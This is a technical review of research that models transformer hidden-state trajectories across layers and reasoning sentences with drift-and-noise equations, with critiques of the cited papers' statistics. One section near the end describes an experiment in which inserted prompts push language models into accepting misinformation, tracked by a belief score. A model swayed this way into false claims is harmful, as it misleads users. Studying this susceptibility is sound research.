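### Errors that do not accumulate

Three further problems follow from how the map is built. The arguments for them are not in the paper and use only the map's definition and the fact that the predicted cloud has the same second moments as the true one.

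Noise that enters at every moment adds up. In *Inferring the Langevin Equation with Uncertainty via Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bae, Ha and Jeong (2024) model the displacement over a short time Δt as a Gaussian with variance 2DΔt, where D is the diffusion coefficient, so doubling the time doubles the variance. For token trajectories, predictions over many layers should therefore be less certain than predictions over one layer, but the noise law makes them equally uncertain.

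The conflict is exact, because the rotate-and-stretch maps chain exactly. For layers 10, 11 and 12,

error from 10 to 12 = B · (error from 10 to 11) + (error from 11 to 12)

where B is the map from layer 11 to layer 12. If the two errors on the right were independent, their variances would add, and layer 12 would be harder to predict from layer 10 than from layer 11. For the law to hold, the two errors must partly cancel. If the cloud and the noise grow at the same rate in every direction, both terms on the right have the same variance, and the correlation between them has to be −0.5. With independent errors, a prediction over twelve layers would have twelve times the variance of a prediction over one. The variances in the GPT-2 plot span a factor of about 100, so a twelvefold difference would be easy to see.

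The errors could depend only on the arrival layer for a much simpler reason. The map's error variance along a singular direction is 2(1 − c)σ'²/N, where N is the number of tokens, σ' is the singular value at the arrival layer, and c is again the correlation between true and predicted coordinates, but calculated without subtracting the mean. The factor σ'²/N is the cloud's mean square in that direction. If c is close to zero in most directions, the variance there is about 2σ'²/N, which doesn't depend on the starting layer. The noise law would then mostly reflect how wide the cloud is at each layer.

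Even between neighbouring layers, where tokens hardly move, c can be near zero because the map matches directions by rank. Suppose two directions have singular values 10.0 and 9.9 at one layer and 9.9 and 10.0 at the next, while every token stays almost where it was. The ranks have swapped, so the map moves each token's first coordinate to the second axis and its second coordinate to the first. The predicted and true coordinates are then uncorrelated, and the error variance is twice the variance of the cloud. Hundreds of the 1,024 singular values may lie close enough together for this to happen. The signs of the singular directions are arbitrary, which has a similar effect. A flipped sign turns c into −c, so with random signs the average of 2(1 − c) is 2 whatever the size of c.

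On this reading, the exponential growth of the noise is the growth of the cloud itself, which is consistent with other measurements. The singular values found by Sarfati and colleagues increase from layer to layer, and *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), by Aubry and his co-authors, reports that an exponential curve describes how hidden states move through the layers better than evenly spaced steps do. The failure with random weights also fits this reading. Tokens in the untrained network keep their neighbours, so c should stay high over short distances and fall over longer ones. The error variance should therefore depend on the starting layer, as it did.

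None of this proves that c is near zero. One could test this by computing c from the recorded trajectories for each direction and pair of layers, or by dividing the error variance by the variance of the cloud and checking whether the ratio is close to 2.

### Noise on a cloud that is already wide enough

The true coordinate along a direction is the predicted coordinate p plus the error e. True and predicted coordinates have the same mean square, s². Squaring and averaging gives

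s² = s² + 2⟨pe⟩ + ⟨e²⟩,  so ⟨pe⟩ = −½⟨e²⟩

where the angle brackets stand for an average over tokens. The errors must therefore be negatively correlated with the predictions, except where the map is perfect. In the one-number example, where each tick shrinks positions to nine tenths on average, the map leaves every token where it is. A token at 2 moves on average to 1.8, so its average error is −0.2, and a token at −2 has an average error of +0.2.

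The noise law replaces e with a random number independent of p, so the average ⟨pe⟩ is zero and the variance of the simulated cloud is s² + ⟨e²⟩ instead of s². With c = 0.9, the variance is 1.2 times the correct value and the cloud is about 10% too wide. With c = 0, the variance is three times the correct value and the cloud is 73% too wide.

A least-squares drift avoids this problem. It pulls predictions toward the average position just enough to make the errors on the fitted tokens uncorrelated with the predictions. The predicted cloud is then narrower than the real one, and adding noise can widen it to match. Sarfati and colleagues could have kept their map and drawn noise that is negatively correlated with the prediction, but that would amount to correcting the drift.

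### Equal variances in every coordinate

In two dimensions, noise that moves tokens only along the diagonal has the same variance in both coordinates. The correlation between the coordinates is 1, so it is easy to see that the noise is not isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction. With many dimensions the signs of such confinement become faint. If isotropic noise lives only in a randomly chosen subspace of k dimensions out of D, the typical size of the correlation between two coordinates is

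√( (D/k − 1) / (D − 1) )

If the noise is spread evenly over a randomly oriented 256-dimensional subspace of a 1,024-dimensional space, the typical correlation between two coordinates is √(3/1023), or about 0.05, and the coordinates' variances differ by only about 8%. With three thousand tokens, even uncorrelated coordinates would show correlations of about 0.02 by chance. A careful comparison of all 523,776 pairs would detect the difference, but a plot of the correlations could easily show no visible pattern. The noise could therefore be absent from three quarters of all directions and still look alike in every coordinate.

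The eigenvalues of the error covariance would be more informative. For isotropic noise and 3,000 tokens, they should lie between about 0.2 and 2.5 times their average, a spread due only to the finite sample. Noise confined to 256 dimensions would leave 768 of the 1,024 eigenvalues at zero. For Llama 2 the researchers used only 1,000 trajectories in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Because 1,000 errors span at most 1,000 directions, no test on that sample could establish isotropy directly.

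The map sets a tighter limit. A correlation can't go below −1, so the error variance along a singular direction can be at most 4σ'²/N, four times the cloud's mean square in that direction. Sarfati and colleagues report that the singular values fall over several orders of magnitude. If the errors were isotropic, their variance would have to stay within the limit for the narrowest direction, so the map would be almost exact in the wide directions and leave very little noise to model. The errors are almost certainly much larger in the wide directions than in the narrow ones.

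The Gaussian shape of the errors is similarly weak evidence. Each of the 1,024 coordinates mixes contributions from many singular directions, and a sum of many weakly related contributions tends to look Gaussian even if the individual ones don't. Measuring the kurtosis of the errors along the leading singular directions would be a stricter test.

### Scoring noise models on held-out tokens

Quemy compares noise models by their average log-likelihood on held-out tokens. Each model predicts a token's step as a Gaussian centred on the drift, with the noise covariance as its spread. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the predicted density at the true step. The unit is the nat, so a lead of one nat means that the model gave the true steps a density e ≈ 2.7 times as high on a geometric average. Unlike R², this score penalises a model whose noise is too wide, too narrow or the wrong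 shape.

He tried two kinds of covariance in his 16 components. A diagonal covariance gives each component its own variance and treats the components as unrelated. A full covariance also describes how the errors in different components vary together. His baselines were Gaussians that predict the same distribution of steps for every token, regardless of its position. The table gives the scores for the step from layer 5 to layer 6 of Pythia-160M, in nats per token.

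| Predicted movement | Diagonal covariance | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Same average step for every token | −2.9 | 7.2 |
| Affine map | 2.7 | 10.8 |
| Average of 64 nearest tokens | 5.5 | 12.5 |

At this transition, the choice of covariance matters more than the drift. A Gaussian that ignores the position but has a full covariance outscores both drifts with diagonal noise. Over all twelve transitions, the two improvements are about equal, with a full covariance gaining a median of 10.4 nats over the position-blind Gaussian with diagonal covariance and an affine drift gaining 9.8. Part of the gain from the full covariance comes from movement that a drift could predict, because the position-blind Gaussian's covariance describes whole steps and not just errors.

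The choice of covariance also affects which drift scores better, so comparing drifts by likelihood is fair only when their noise models match. With diagonal noise for both, the local average beats the affine map at all twelve transitions. If only the affine map gets a full covariance, it wins at eight of the twelve. The position-blind Gaussian with full covariance beats the local average with diagonal noise at four transitions in Quemy's table, though he gives three in the text. When the local average and the affine map both get a full covariance, the local average again wins at all twelve, by 1.1 to 7.6 nats, and this result holds for three random seeds.

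The errors are also correlated, since moving from a diagonal to a full covariance raises the affine map's score by between 2.9 and 12.3 nats, with a median of 5.8. If the 16 components formed eight pairs, a correlation of about 0.87 within each pair would produce roughly the median gain. Isotropic noise has no correlations along any set of perpendicular axes, so the errors of these averaged paths are clearly not isotropic. The result doesn't transfer directly to GPT-2, because the model, the drift and the averaging are different.

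The last baseline uses one distribution of steps for the whole network and scores between −44 and −118 nats, far below every other model at every transition. Steps at different depths differ too much in size and direction for one distribution to fit them all.

### Noise that depends on position

Quemy also concludes that the noise changes with the token's position, because the local average, whose covariance comes from the 64 nearest tokens, outscores an affine map with one covariance for the whole cloud. But this comparison changes both the drift and the noise. The step from layer 8 to layer 9 partly separates them. There the local average explains slightly less of the step's variance than the affine map, but its log-likelihood is 1.1 nats higher. The most natural explanation is that its noise fits better, though it could also be more accurate in low-variance components, which barely affect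 R². Scoring the quadratic drift, which predicts best, with a constant covariance and then with one that varies with position would settle this.

Some of the variation may come from sampling error in the paths of rare tokens. If rare tokens gather in certain parts of the cloud, the scatter there will be larger even if the layers act the same way in every region. Quemy could check this by repeating the fit using only common tokens.

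Position-dependent noise also has a consequence for the test of whether tokens move downhill. Bae and colleagues point out that where diffusion varies from place to place, the drift contains an extra term, the divergence of D, in addition to the force. The formula for a cloud in equilibrium becomes

a = D ∇log p + ∇·D

and the drift no longer needs to have a positive inner product with the density gradient everywhere. Quemy's controls with position-dependent noise included this term and still passed the test at every token, so the term would have to be far larger in the real data to rescue the formula.

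All these comparisons are between Gaussian models, so they can't show that the errors are Gaussian. Tokens at the same point in representation space may move in one of several directions depending on their contexts, and the best single Gaussian would then assign probability to the gap between those directions, where few tokens end up. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) allows for this in its equation for reasoning steps by letting the drift and the noise depend on a hidden regime.

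### Regression error and diffusion

Researchers can check that the noise in a physical system behaves like a diffusion by recording the system more often. Bae and colleagues estimate the drift and the diffusion by averaging the step and the squared step over a short interval and dividing by the interval's length. These estimates become exact as the interval shrinks to zero. Pythia-160M has only twelve layers and computes no hidden states between them, so researchers can measure the covariance of the steps across a layer but cannot use a shorter interval to make the same check.

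For the noise term to be a diffusion, errors at successive layers would also have to be independent, but Quemy's simulations suggest that part of each token's error persists from layer to layer. He is therefore right to treat the term as a regression error and not as an established diffusion.

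## Turning the fit into a continuous equation and simulating it

Sarfati and colleagues fit a map and a noise law that describe jumps between discrete layers. They rewrite both as a Langevin equation in which depth runs continuously from 1 to 24, so that they can simulate paths and write an equation for the density.

Sarfati and colleagues derive their equation from the measured shapes of the token clouds, without using the network's weights. Researchers more often treat depth as time by reading the network's update as one step of a numerical solver, and *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) motivates the trajectory view of a transformer in this way.

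### From a whole layer to an instant

Their discrete model is

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t,τ)

where R holds the singular directions, Λ holds the ratios of singular values σᵢ(t+τ)/σᵢ(t), and w is the noise. Let τ be a small fraction of a layer, and write a dot for the rate of change with depth. Then

R(t+τ) ≈ R + τ Ṙ  and  Λ(t,τ) ≈ I + τ Ṡ

where Ṡ is the diagonal matrix with entries σ̇ᵢ/σᵢ. If a singular value grows from 20 to 30 over one layer at a constant percentage rate, its entry in Ṡ is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Multiplying out and dropping the terms in τ² gives

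R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ ≈ I + τ (ṘRᵀ + RṠRᵀ)

The identity I does not move the token, so the drift, or displacement per unit of depth, is the bracket applied to x.

The first term in the bracket, ṘRᵀ, rotates tokens without changing their distance from the origin. It is antisymmetric because RRᵀ equals I at every depth, and differentiating this gives ṘRᵀ + (ṘRᵀ)ᵀ = 0. The second term, RṠRᵀ, is symmetric and moves tokens outward or inward along the singular directions. The drift is the gradient of a scalar function only if the singular directions stop turning, so the equation has a circulating part by construction.

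The noise needs more care. At τ = 0 the map returns the token's own position and the error must be zero, but the fitted law gives a variance of α exp(λt). The law therefore can't hold for very short intervals. In the continuous equation, the noise strength is instead the rate at which the law's variance grows with depth, αλ exp(λt):

dx = (ṘRᵀ + RṠRᵀ) x dt + √(αλ exp(λt)) dW

### Too little noise over one layer, too much over many

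This equation doesn't reproduce the noise law it came from. The noise variance that enters between layers t and t+1 is

α (exp(λ(t+1)) − exp(λt))

The measured error of a one-layer prediction has variance α exp(λ(t+1)). Over one layer, the equation adds a fraction 1 − exp(−λ) of that variance, which is about a sixth (0.165) for GPT-2's λ of 0.18. This fraction is calculated from the published formulas and does not appear in the paper.

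The drift then stretches the noise already added, along with the rest of the cloud. The table shows the effect over longer spans for a cloud whose variance grows by 20% per layer, the same rate as the noise. These figures are also calculated rather than measured.

| Layers simulated | Noise entered, as a share of the measured error variance | Same, after stretching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
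| 4 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 2.2 |
| 23 | 0.98 | 4.1 |

After stretching, the equation matches the measured variance only for spans of five or six layers. The mismatch at other spans is unavoidable because the equation's independent pushes add up from layer to layer, whereas the errors described by the noise law do not.

### The equation for the density

The matching Fokker-Planck equation for the density P(x, t) of the whole ensemble is

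∂P/∂t = −∇·[(ṘRᵀ + RṠRᵀ) x P] + ½ αλ exp(λt) ∇²P

The rotating part of the drift moves dense regions around without thinning them, and the stretching part spreads them out as the cloud grows. The noise blurs the density equally in all directions.

Solving this equation on a grid with ten points per coordinate would require 10¹⁰²⁴ points. Sarfati and colleagues call the computation prohibitive and instead simulate individual paths with the Langevin equation.

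There is a third way that needs neither a grid nor random numbers. The drift is linear and the noise does not depend on position, so the tokens that start at one point spread into a Gaussian cloud. Its centre is the rotate-and-stretch prediction. Along singular direction i of the arrival layer t', its variance is

Vᵢ = αλ × integral from t to t' of exp(λs) · (σᵢ(t')/σᵢ(s))² ds

The density of the ensemble is the average of these Gaussians over all starting points. Standard methods for linear equations with Gaussian noise give this result, and using it would have let the researchers compare the model with the data without sampling error from the simulation.

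### Positions between the layers

A continuous equation needs R and the singular values at every depth, but the recordings supply them only after whole layers. Sarfati and colleagues suggest fitting the singular values with a spline, a smooth curve through the known points, and they interpolate the directions with a matrix logarithm.

In a plane, this is easy to picture. If the singular directions turn by 40 degrees over a layer, they should have turned by 10 degrees a quarter of the way through. Averaging the entries of the two matrices would not achieve this, since the average of two rotations is in general not a rotation. The matrix logarithm extracts the equivalent of the angle in any number of dimensions:

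R(t+s) = R(t) exp( s · log( R(t)ᵀR(t+1) ) ),  0 ≤ s ≤ 1

Multiplying the logarithm by s takes a fraction of the turn, and the exponential converts the result back into a rotation.

The interpolated positions do not correspond to anything in the network. GPT-2 computes a state partway through each layer, after attention and before the feed-forward block, but the equation's position at t = 12.5 does not estimate that state. Sarfati and colleagues state that the interpolated positions have no interpretive value and may be useful only for the mathematics.

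Some of the interpolated motion is clearly artificial. If two directions with almost equal singular values swap ranks, the interpolation rotates the cloud by 90 degrees in their plane over one layer, even if no real token moved. SVD also leaves the signs of the directions arbitrary, and if two of them change sign between layers, the interpolation rotates the cloud by 180 degrees. If an odd number change sign, no rotation connects the two layers, and the analyst must flip one direction by hand before taking the logarithm.

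At whole layers, the results depend less on the interpolation than Sarfati and colleagues imply when they warn that their results depend on the values of R and the singular values at all depths, and that they therefore expect discrepancies. The centre of each Gaussian is the same under every interpolation. R(s) does not appear in the formula for Vᵢ, because rotation does not change noise that is equally strong in all directions, so only the interpolated singular values matter. If a singular value's square rises steadily by 20% over a layer, the noise from that layer grows by a factor between 1 and 1.2, depending on when it enters.

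Interpolation is therefore a poor explanation for a large discrepancy at a whole layer. Rotations can still contribute to the discrepancy through the solver's numerical errors. For example, approximating a quarter-turn with ten straight steps makes the vectors 13% too long.

### How many parameters are "few"

According to the paper's abstract, the stochastic equation has few parameters. The noise has only two, α and λ, but the drift needs the singular directions and singular values of all 24 layers, which works out to about 12.6 million numbers. That is 3.5% of the number of weights in GPT-2 medium. Nearly all of these 12.6 million numbers are in the 24 rotations.

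The equation replaces all 24 layers of GPT-2 medium with about as many parameters as a single layer, which has about 12.6 million weights. This is a real reduction, but only the noise term has few parameters. An ensemble of 3,000 trajectories contains about 74 million recorded coordinates, or six per parameter.

The paper finds that 256 directions are nearly enough for the prediction, which suggests a smaller version of the equation that keeps only the 256 leading directions at each layer. This version would need about 5.5 million numbers. The published equation doesn't include this reduction.

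### Four layers in GPT-2

Sarfati and colleagues tested the continuous equation by simulating movement from layer 12 to layer 16. They started at the real positions after layer 12, ran ten random paths from each, and visually compared the simulated and true clouds at layers 13 to 16. They projected both clouds onto the plane of the first and second singular directions and onto the plane of the third and fourth, and overlaid their contour lines. They report that the simulated clouds closely match the true ones.

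Much of this agreement is automatic, because the drift's rotate-and-stretch map reproduces the cloud's second moments by construction. The contours can still reveal errors in the cloud's finer shape or in the noise.

Errors in the noise would be hard to see in these planes, because the plots use the four directions in which the cloud is widest. If the noise adds a variance of 1 in every direction, a direction in which the cloud has a variance of 50 becomes only 1% wider, while one with a variance of 0.01 becomes ten times as wide. Plotting, say, the 500th and 501st directions would be a much stricter test of the noise. The simulation also avoids the first and last layers, where the noise law fails in several models.

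### Twelve layers in Pythia

In a harder test, Quemy started each held-out token at its real layer 0 position in his 16 components and applied the fitted law twelve times, each time adding the predicted push and a random draw from the fitted noise. The simulation never uses the real intermediate states, so errors can build up.

The simulated tokens end up too close together. Their spread is 0.53 of the real spread in the middle of the network, 0.87 at the last layer before the final normalisation, and about a quarter after the last transition, which includes that normalisation. Quemy writes that the mid-network figures match the few-layer simulations of Sarfati and colleagues. That is hard to reconcile with their paper, which gives no figures for spread and reports close agreement. Their drift with added noise should, if anything, make the simulated tokens too spread out.

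Quemy considered two technical causes for the collapse. Averaging over the 64 nearest tokens at every step might shrink any cloud, but the same procedure widened an artificial cloud of constant size to 2.0 times its true spread. Chaining the fitted linear maps also made the cloud too wide, at 1.7 times the true spread. Quemy takes these results to rule out both causes and suspects that the noise is responsible. He argues that the fitted noise mixes true step-to-step randomness with properties that a token keeps through the whole network. A simulation that draws new noise at every layer loses those properties.

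To test this, he gave each simulated token the recorded errors of one real token at all layers, instead of independent draws. He kept the drift and the size of the noise at each layer the same. The simulated spread was then 0.93 to 1.19 times the real spread over the eleven layers before the final normalisation, compared with 0.45 to 0.91 times for independent draws. At the last transition it was still only 0.47 times the real spread, so the shortfall there has another cause.

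The experiment is good evidence that errors at successive layers are related, but it is not a working simulation, because it uses errors recorded from real tokens. Quemy acknowledges that his law cannot yet replace the real trajectories, and says that the equation of Sarfati and colleagues effectively can. However, the two were tested very differently, since Sarfati and colleagues tested their equation over four middle layers, with a drift built from the true clouds.

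### What a token keeps

Quemy also looked directly for properties that persist with depth. He computed four quantities for each averaged path at each layer: the cosine between the token's vector and the mean direction of the cloud, the length of the vector, how evenly its size spreads over the 768 coordinates, and the local density, measured by the distance to the tenth-nearest token.

Tokens that start close to the common direction mostly finish close to it. Across tokens, the rank correlation between the cosine at entry and the cosine at exit is 0.76, where 1 means an unchanged order and 0 means no relation.

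To get a measure that uses all thirteen layers, Quemy standardised each quantity within each layer and computed the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between tokens. The correlation for the cosine is 0.75 on Wikipedia text, 0.67 on the Pile and 0.77 in the larger Pythia. For the local density it ranges from 0.79 to 0.87 across the same three settings, so a token in a sparse region tends to stay in one.

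The rankings by the other two quantities, length and evenness, are partly preserved in Pythia-410M (+0.47 and +0.59, respectively). In Pythia-160M, the ranking by length is nearly lost (−0.17), and the ranking by evenness partly reverses (−0.59), but only at the last layer.

Some of this persistence may come from the averaging, because a rare token's path is an average over the same few sentences at every layer. If those sentences are unusual, the path will probably lie in a sparse region at every layer, whatever the layers do. Repeating the measurement with only tokens that occur more than a thousand times would show how much persistence remains. The residual connections also contribute, because each layer adds to the previous state instead of replacing it.

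### Why an equation without memory loses this

In a Langevin equation, a token's future motion depends only on its current position and on random pushes that are independent of earlier ones. Two simulated tokens at the same position therefore have the same future on average, however they got there.

Suppose a token's position at each layer is u + η, where u is fixed for each token and has variance 0.8 across tokens, and η is new noise at every layer, with variance 0.2. The correlation between a token's positions at any two layers is then 0.8, however far apart the layers are. The best rule that uses only the current position multiplies it by 0.8 and adds noise with variance 0.36. Simulating this rule keeps the variance across tokens at the correct value of 1, but the correlation between a token's starting position and its position twelve layers later falls to 0.8¹², or about 0.07, instead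 of staying at 0.8.

To keep a correlation of 0.76 over twelve steps, a rule of this kind would have to keep about 0.98 at every step. The position would therefore have to contain nearly everything that distinguishes one token from another. Quemy's 16 components cannot contain that much, because they miss most of the variance at layer 0.

In statistical physics, when one tracks only some variables of a larger deterministic system, the exact equation for them contains a term for their present values, a term for their past values and a random force. Physicists can drop the term for the past when the untracked variables change much faster than the tracked ones. A transformer doesn't meet this condition, because the untracked part of the state carries over from layer to layer just as the tracked part does.

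But missing memory does not by itself explain why Quemy's simulated cloud is too narrow. The memoryless rule gives the correct width in the example with u and η, and this holds in general. If the simulated cloud is right at one layer and the rule gives the correct distribution of next positions from every point, the cloud is also right at the next layer, even if the real tokens' next positions depend on earlier layers. So if the cloud collapses, the fitted one-step rule is wrong somewhere.

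Local averaging could make the simulation wrong in a way the control would miss. The nearest neighbours of a token at the edge of the cloud lie mostly further in, so their average step is too close to that of a central token. This flattens the estimated drift. Suppose it halves the drift in a one-dimensional model with a noise variance of 0.19, over twelve steps. If the true rule multiplies positions by 0.9, which keeps the cloud the same size, the simulation uses 0.95 and the cloud ends up 29% too wide. If the true rule multiplies them by 1.1, the simulation uses 1.05 and the cloud reaches only 64% of its true width.

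Quemy's artificial cloud had a constant size and came out too wide, as in the first case, whereas real clouds grow with depth, as in the second. His experiment with recorded errors doesn't decide between the explanations, because the outward push that a flattened drift misses would end up in those errors and point in roughly the same direction at every layer. An artificial cloud that grows like the real one, with independent noise, would be a better control. The factor of 1.7 from the linear maps also needs explaining, since a least-squares map with the full covariance of its errors should reproduce the spread of the tokens it was fitted on. Perhaps the noise in that run lacked the correlations between components.

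Quemy proposes, as future work, a law in which each token has its own component that stays fixed along its trajectory. Drawing this component at random once for each simulated token would be enough to reproduce the statistics of the ensemble. Predicting where a particular new token goes would require first estimating its component from its early layers.

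## Applying the same equations to steps of reasoning

Researchers have also fitted drift and noise to paths along a chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. Instead of following one token position through the layers, one can record the last layer's hidden state at the end of every sentence. Time is then the sentence number t, and the path is h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call a path through the layers vertical and a path along the generated text horizontal.

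A step from the end of one sentence to the end of the next involves far more computation than a step from one layer to the next, because the model runs all its layers once for every token in the sentence. If the program picks each token at random from the predicted distribution, part of the noise is truly random, whereas a path through the layers is deterministic.

The recorded state also has little direct influence on the next one. The network uses the last layer's output only to choose the next token, and attention at later positions uses the states that enter the layers, not the final one. An equation that predicts h_{t+1} from h_t therefore works mostly because both vectors reflect the same text.

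### One linear law for all sentences

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 9,800 reasoning chains from eight open models, ranging from Gemma 2B to Llama 2 70B, on eight question sets, including school mathematics and common sense. The chains contain about 40,000 transitions between sentences, or only about four per chain. They discarded steps shorter than a threshold to remove minor variations.

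They worked in 40 principal components, which hold about half of the variance. They chose 40 to keep the model manageable and do not claim that the paths stay in those directions. Their appendix mistakenly gives the square root of the discarded share as 0.50, which would mean that the components hold three quarters of the variance.

A single linear equation for all transitions, h_{t+1} ≈ A h_t + c, reached an R² of 0.51. The paper does not explain how it combined vectors from models of different widths, which range from 2,048 to 8,192 numbers, in one regression.

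The distribution of the fit residuals' lengths had several peaks, and neither a Gaussian nor a Laplace distribution matched it. Carson and Reisizadeh interpret the peaks as phases of reasoning, by analogy with a particle that jitters in one of two wells and occasionally crosses to the other. However, the wells produce two peaks in the distribution of the particle's position, while the random pushes on it remain Gaussian. The analogy applies to peaks in the residuals only if a single sentence is often long enough for a crossing.

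The peaks could have simpler explanations. Hidden states have different typical lengths in different models, so combining data from eight models could produce several peaks even without any phases. The last layer also mainly encodes the next token, so the hidden state at the end of a sentence may differ depending on whether the next token is "Therefore" or a digit. Plotting the errors separately for each model, question set and next token would show whether any peaks remain.

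An experiment by Jaca and colleagues suggests that generated text would produce uneven errors anyway. They slightly altered the prompt's starting vectors in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that always chose the most probable token. The altered and unaltered runs usually produced the same tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states could shrink. When the tokens first differed, that distance jumped. Smooth exponential growth fitted the distances poorly. If small differences usually have no effect on the text but occasionally change its course, a single Gaussian noise term per sentence is a poor model of them.

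### Switching between four laws

Carson and Reisizadeh replaced the single law with four, and let a hidden regime Z decide which one applies:

P(Z_{t+1} = j | Z_t = i) = T_ij

h_{t+1} = h_t + V( M_Z Vᵀh_t + b_Z ) + ε,  ε ~ N(0, Σ_Z)

Here Z is the regime Z_t, a number from 1 to 4. The columns of V are the 40 principal directions, so Vᵀh_t is the state in 40 coordinates. Each regime has its own 40 × 40 matrix M, shift b and noise covariance Σ, and the table T holds the probabilities of moving between regimes. Within a regime the drift is affine, as in Quemy's simplest law, and the noise is Gaussian, but switching between regimes allows the distribution of errors to have several peaks.

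Z is hidden, so the fitting algorithm alternates between two steps. It estimates how probable each regime is at each sentence, then refits every regime's law by least squares, weighting the sentences by those probabilities. Four regimes scored best on standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, although the researchers acknowledge that the real pattern of peaks is more complex.

They then removed parts of the model. A lower negative log-likelihood is better.

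| Model | R² | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 components | 0.74 | 78 |
| Four regimes, all coordinates | 0.60 | 210 |
| One regime, 40 components | 0.58 | 155 |
| One linear law, for reference | 0.51 | 180 |
| Four regimes, each with only a constant shift | 0.35 | 290 |

The gain in R² from 0.58 to 0.74 is the fairest measure of what switching adds, since both models use 40 components. Likelihoods computed in 40 coordinates cannot be compared with those computed in thousands, because they are densities over spaces of different dimension. The paper's text gives the four-regime model's held-out R² as 0.68, not 0.74, and does not explain the difference.

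A more serious doubt concerns how the model infers which regime applies. Suppose a coin toss sets the next position to +1 or −1. No law can predict the result, but a two-regime model that infers the regime from the outcome will reach an R² of nearly 1. The paper's prediction formula correctly uses regime probabilities based only on the states up to sentence t. However, the algorithm it names for computing them, forward-backward, also uses later states, and the appendix defines the probabilities from the whole chain. If the researchers used those values for prediction, part of the gain comes from information in later states.

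The four regimes also have not been compared with independent labels of the sentences. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that they are phases such as systematic decomposition, answer synthesis and failure loops, but these names are guesses about four groups of errors.

### Applying the law to other models

The researchers fitted the switching law to Llama 2 70B on the GSM-8K mathematics problems, where it had an R² of 0.73. The R² was 0.65 for the same model on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions. For Mistral 7B, it was 0.48 on GSM-8K and 0.37 on StrategyQA. The R² of the other laws also fell modestly on a new task and more on a new family of models.

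The 0.73 is probably too high. According to the appendix, the researchers used all available chains for a model and task both to fit the law and to score it, so the 0.73 comes from the same chains the law was fitted to. If the eight models had answered the eight question sets equally often, each combination of model and question set would have about 625 transitions. The four regimes together use 164 coefficients for every coordinate they predict. With 625 transitions, a regression with that many coefficients would be expected to explain about a quarter of the variance even in pure noise. The drop from 0.73 to 0.65 may therefore be poor evidence of how the two tasks differ.

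Another problem with transfer between models is that the third principal component of Llama has no particular relation to the third component of Mistral, and the researchers do not say how they matched them. A rule that moves every coordinate part of the way back to its average would work along any axes, so the scores of 0.48 and 0.37 could reflect only a shared tendency of this kind. A law with a separate rate for each coordinate and no regimes would be a useful comparison. The researchers report that their model often beats a simple linear one in these transfers, but they do not show the figures.

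### Predicting whether a model accepts misinformation

In a separate experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh had Llama 2 70B and Gemma 7B generate about 3,000 chains of roughly 50 sentences each on twelve misinformation themes, such as false health claims. In some chains they inserted prompts that pushed the model toward the false claim. After every sentence they asked the model whether the claim was true and computed a belief score, P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)). In most chains the score stayed near 0 or moved sharply toward 1.

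They fitted a model with three regimes: rejecting the claim, wavering and accepting it. This time the regimes correspond to a measured quantity, the belief score. The model predicted whether the final score would exceed 0.5 with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma. In the paper's table, a linear model reached 55% and 52%, and a small recurrent neural network 68% and 65%.

The paper reports different scores for these baselines in its text and its table. For predicting the next hidden state, the text gives the linear model an R² of about 0.45, while the table gives 0.35 for Llama and 0.33 for Gemma. The recurrent network scores 0.57 to 0.58 in the text, but 0.48 and 0.46 in the table. The switching model outperforms both baselines either way, but by different margins. To prevent misuse, the researchers released only aggregate statistics, so outsiders cannot check which figures are right.

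The missing baseline is a rule that predicts acceptance only from whether a chain contained the misleading prompts. If most of those chains ended in acceptance, this rule would be accurate without any hidden states. The simulations also depend on knowing where the prompts are, because they add a fixed displacement, estimated from real misled chains, at chosen sentences. Without this displacement, the rapid shifts disappear. The fitted law therefore describes how a chain continues after a displacement, but it doesn't predict how large a displacement a new prompt will cause.

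### Laws and shapes in later studies

Shuffling the order of the sentences tests whether an equation describes how representations move from one sentence to the next or only the shape they form. A law that predicts each representation from the one before should fail on the shuffled order, but the number of dimensions the representations occupy stays the same.

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*. They took sentence-end states from four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version trained further for reasoning. They compressed these states with a small network that they trained to place neighbouring sentences close together, then fitted a switching linear law with the same structure as the one above.

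On GSM8K and the MATH-500 competition problems, the switching law raised R² by 0.035 to 0.116 over a single linear law in three of the pairs. The average gain was 0.064, well below the 0.16 that Carson and Reisizadeh found. On shuffled sentences, the switching law did worse than the single law in every case, by 0.05 to 0.44. This suggests that the gains did not come from choosing regimes with hindsight, since a model that did so should also do well on shuffled sentences.

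Harrasse and colleagues argue that training for reasoning gives a model a richer set of regimes, but in all six of their comparisons, the regimes improved predictions more for the base model than for the reasoning model. The reasoning models' regimes did last longer, 1.2 to 2.8 times as long in the same comparisons.

To get more independent labels, they also had a separate language model assign every sentence to a stage of reasoning they had defined, and different stages fell into different regimes. Position in the chain could explain much of this agreement, since early sentences set up a problem and late ones state the answer. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) grouped reasoning steps into clusters, estimated the probabilities of moving between them, and found that the order of the clusters is highly correlated with position. Comparing stages and regimes among sentences at the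 same position would be a stricter test.

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, recorded the last token's state at each generation step and found that the paths these states form often have fewer than ten local dimensions in the later layers. The dimension alone did not reliably predict how well a model reasons, and it gives no information about where a path goes next.

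Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, propose an equation in which the state moves down a potential while the context pushes it. They never fit the equation, and instead relate three shape statistics to the quality of the generated text. They note that a theorem guarantees that the potential exists, but even an arbitrary drift is partly a gradient, so the potential's existence is no evidence that its slope matters.

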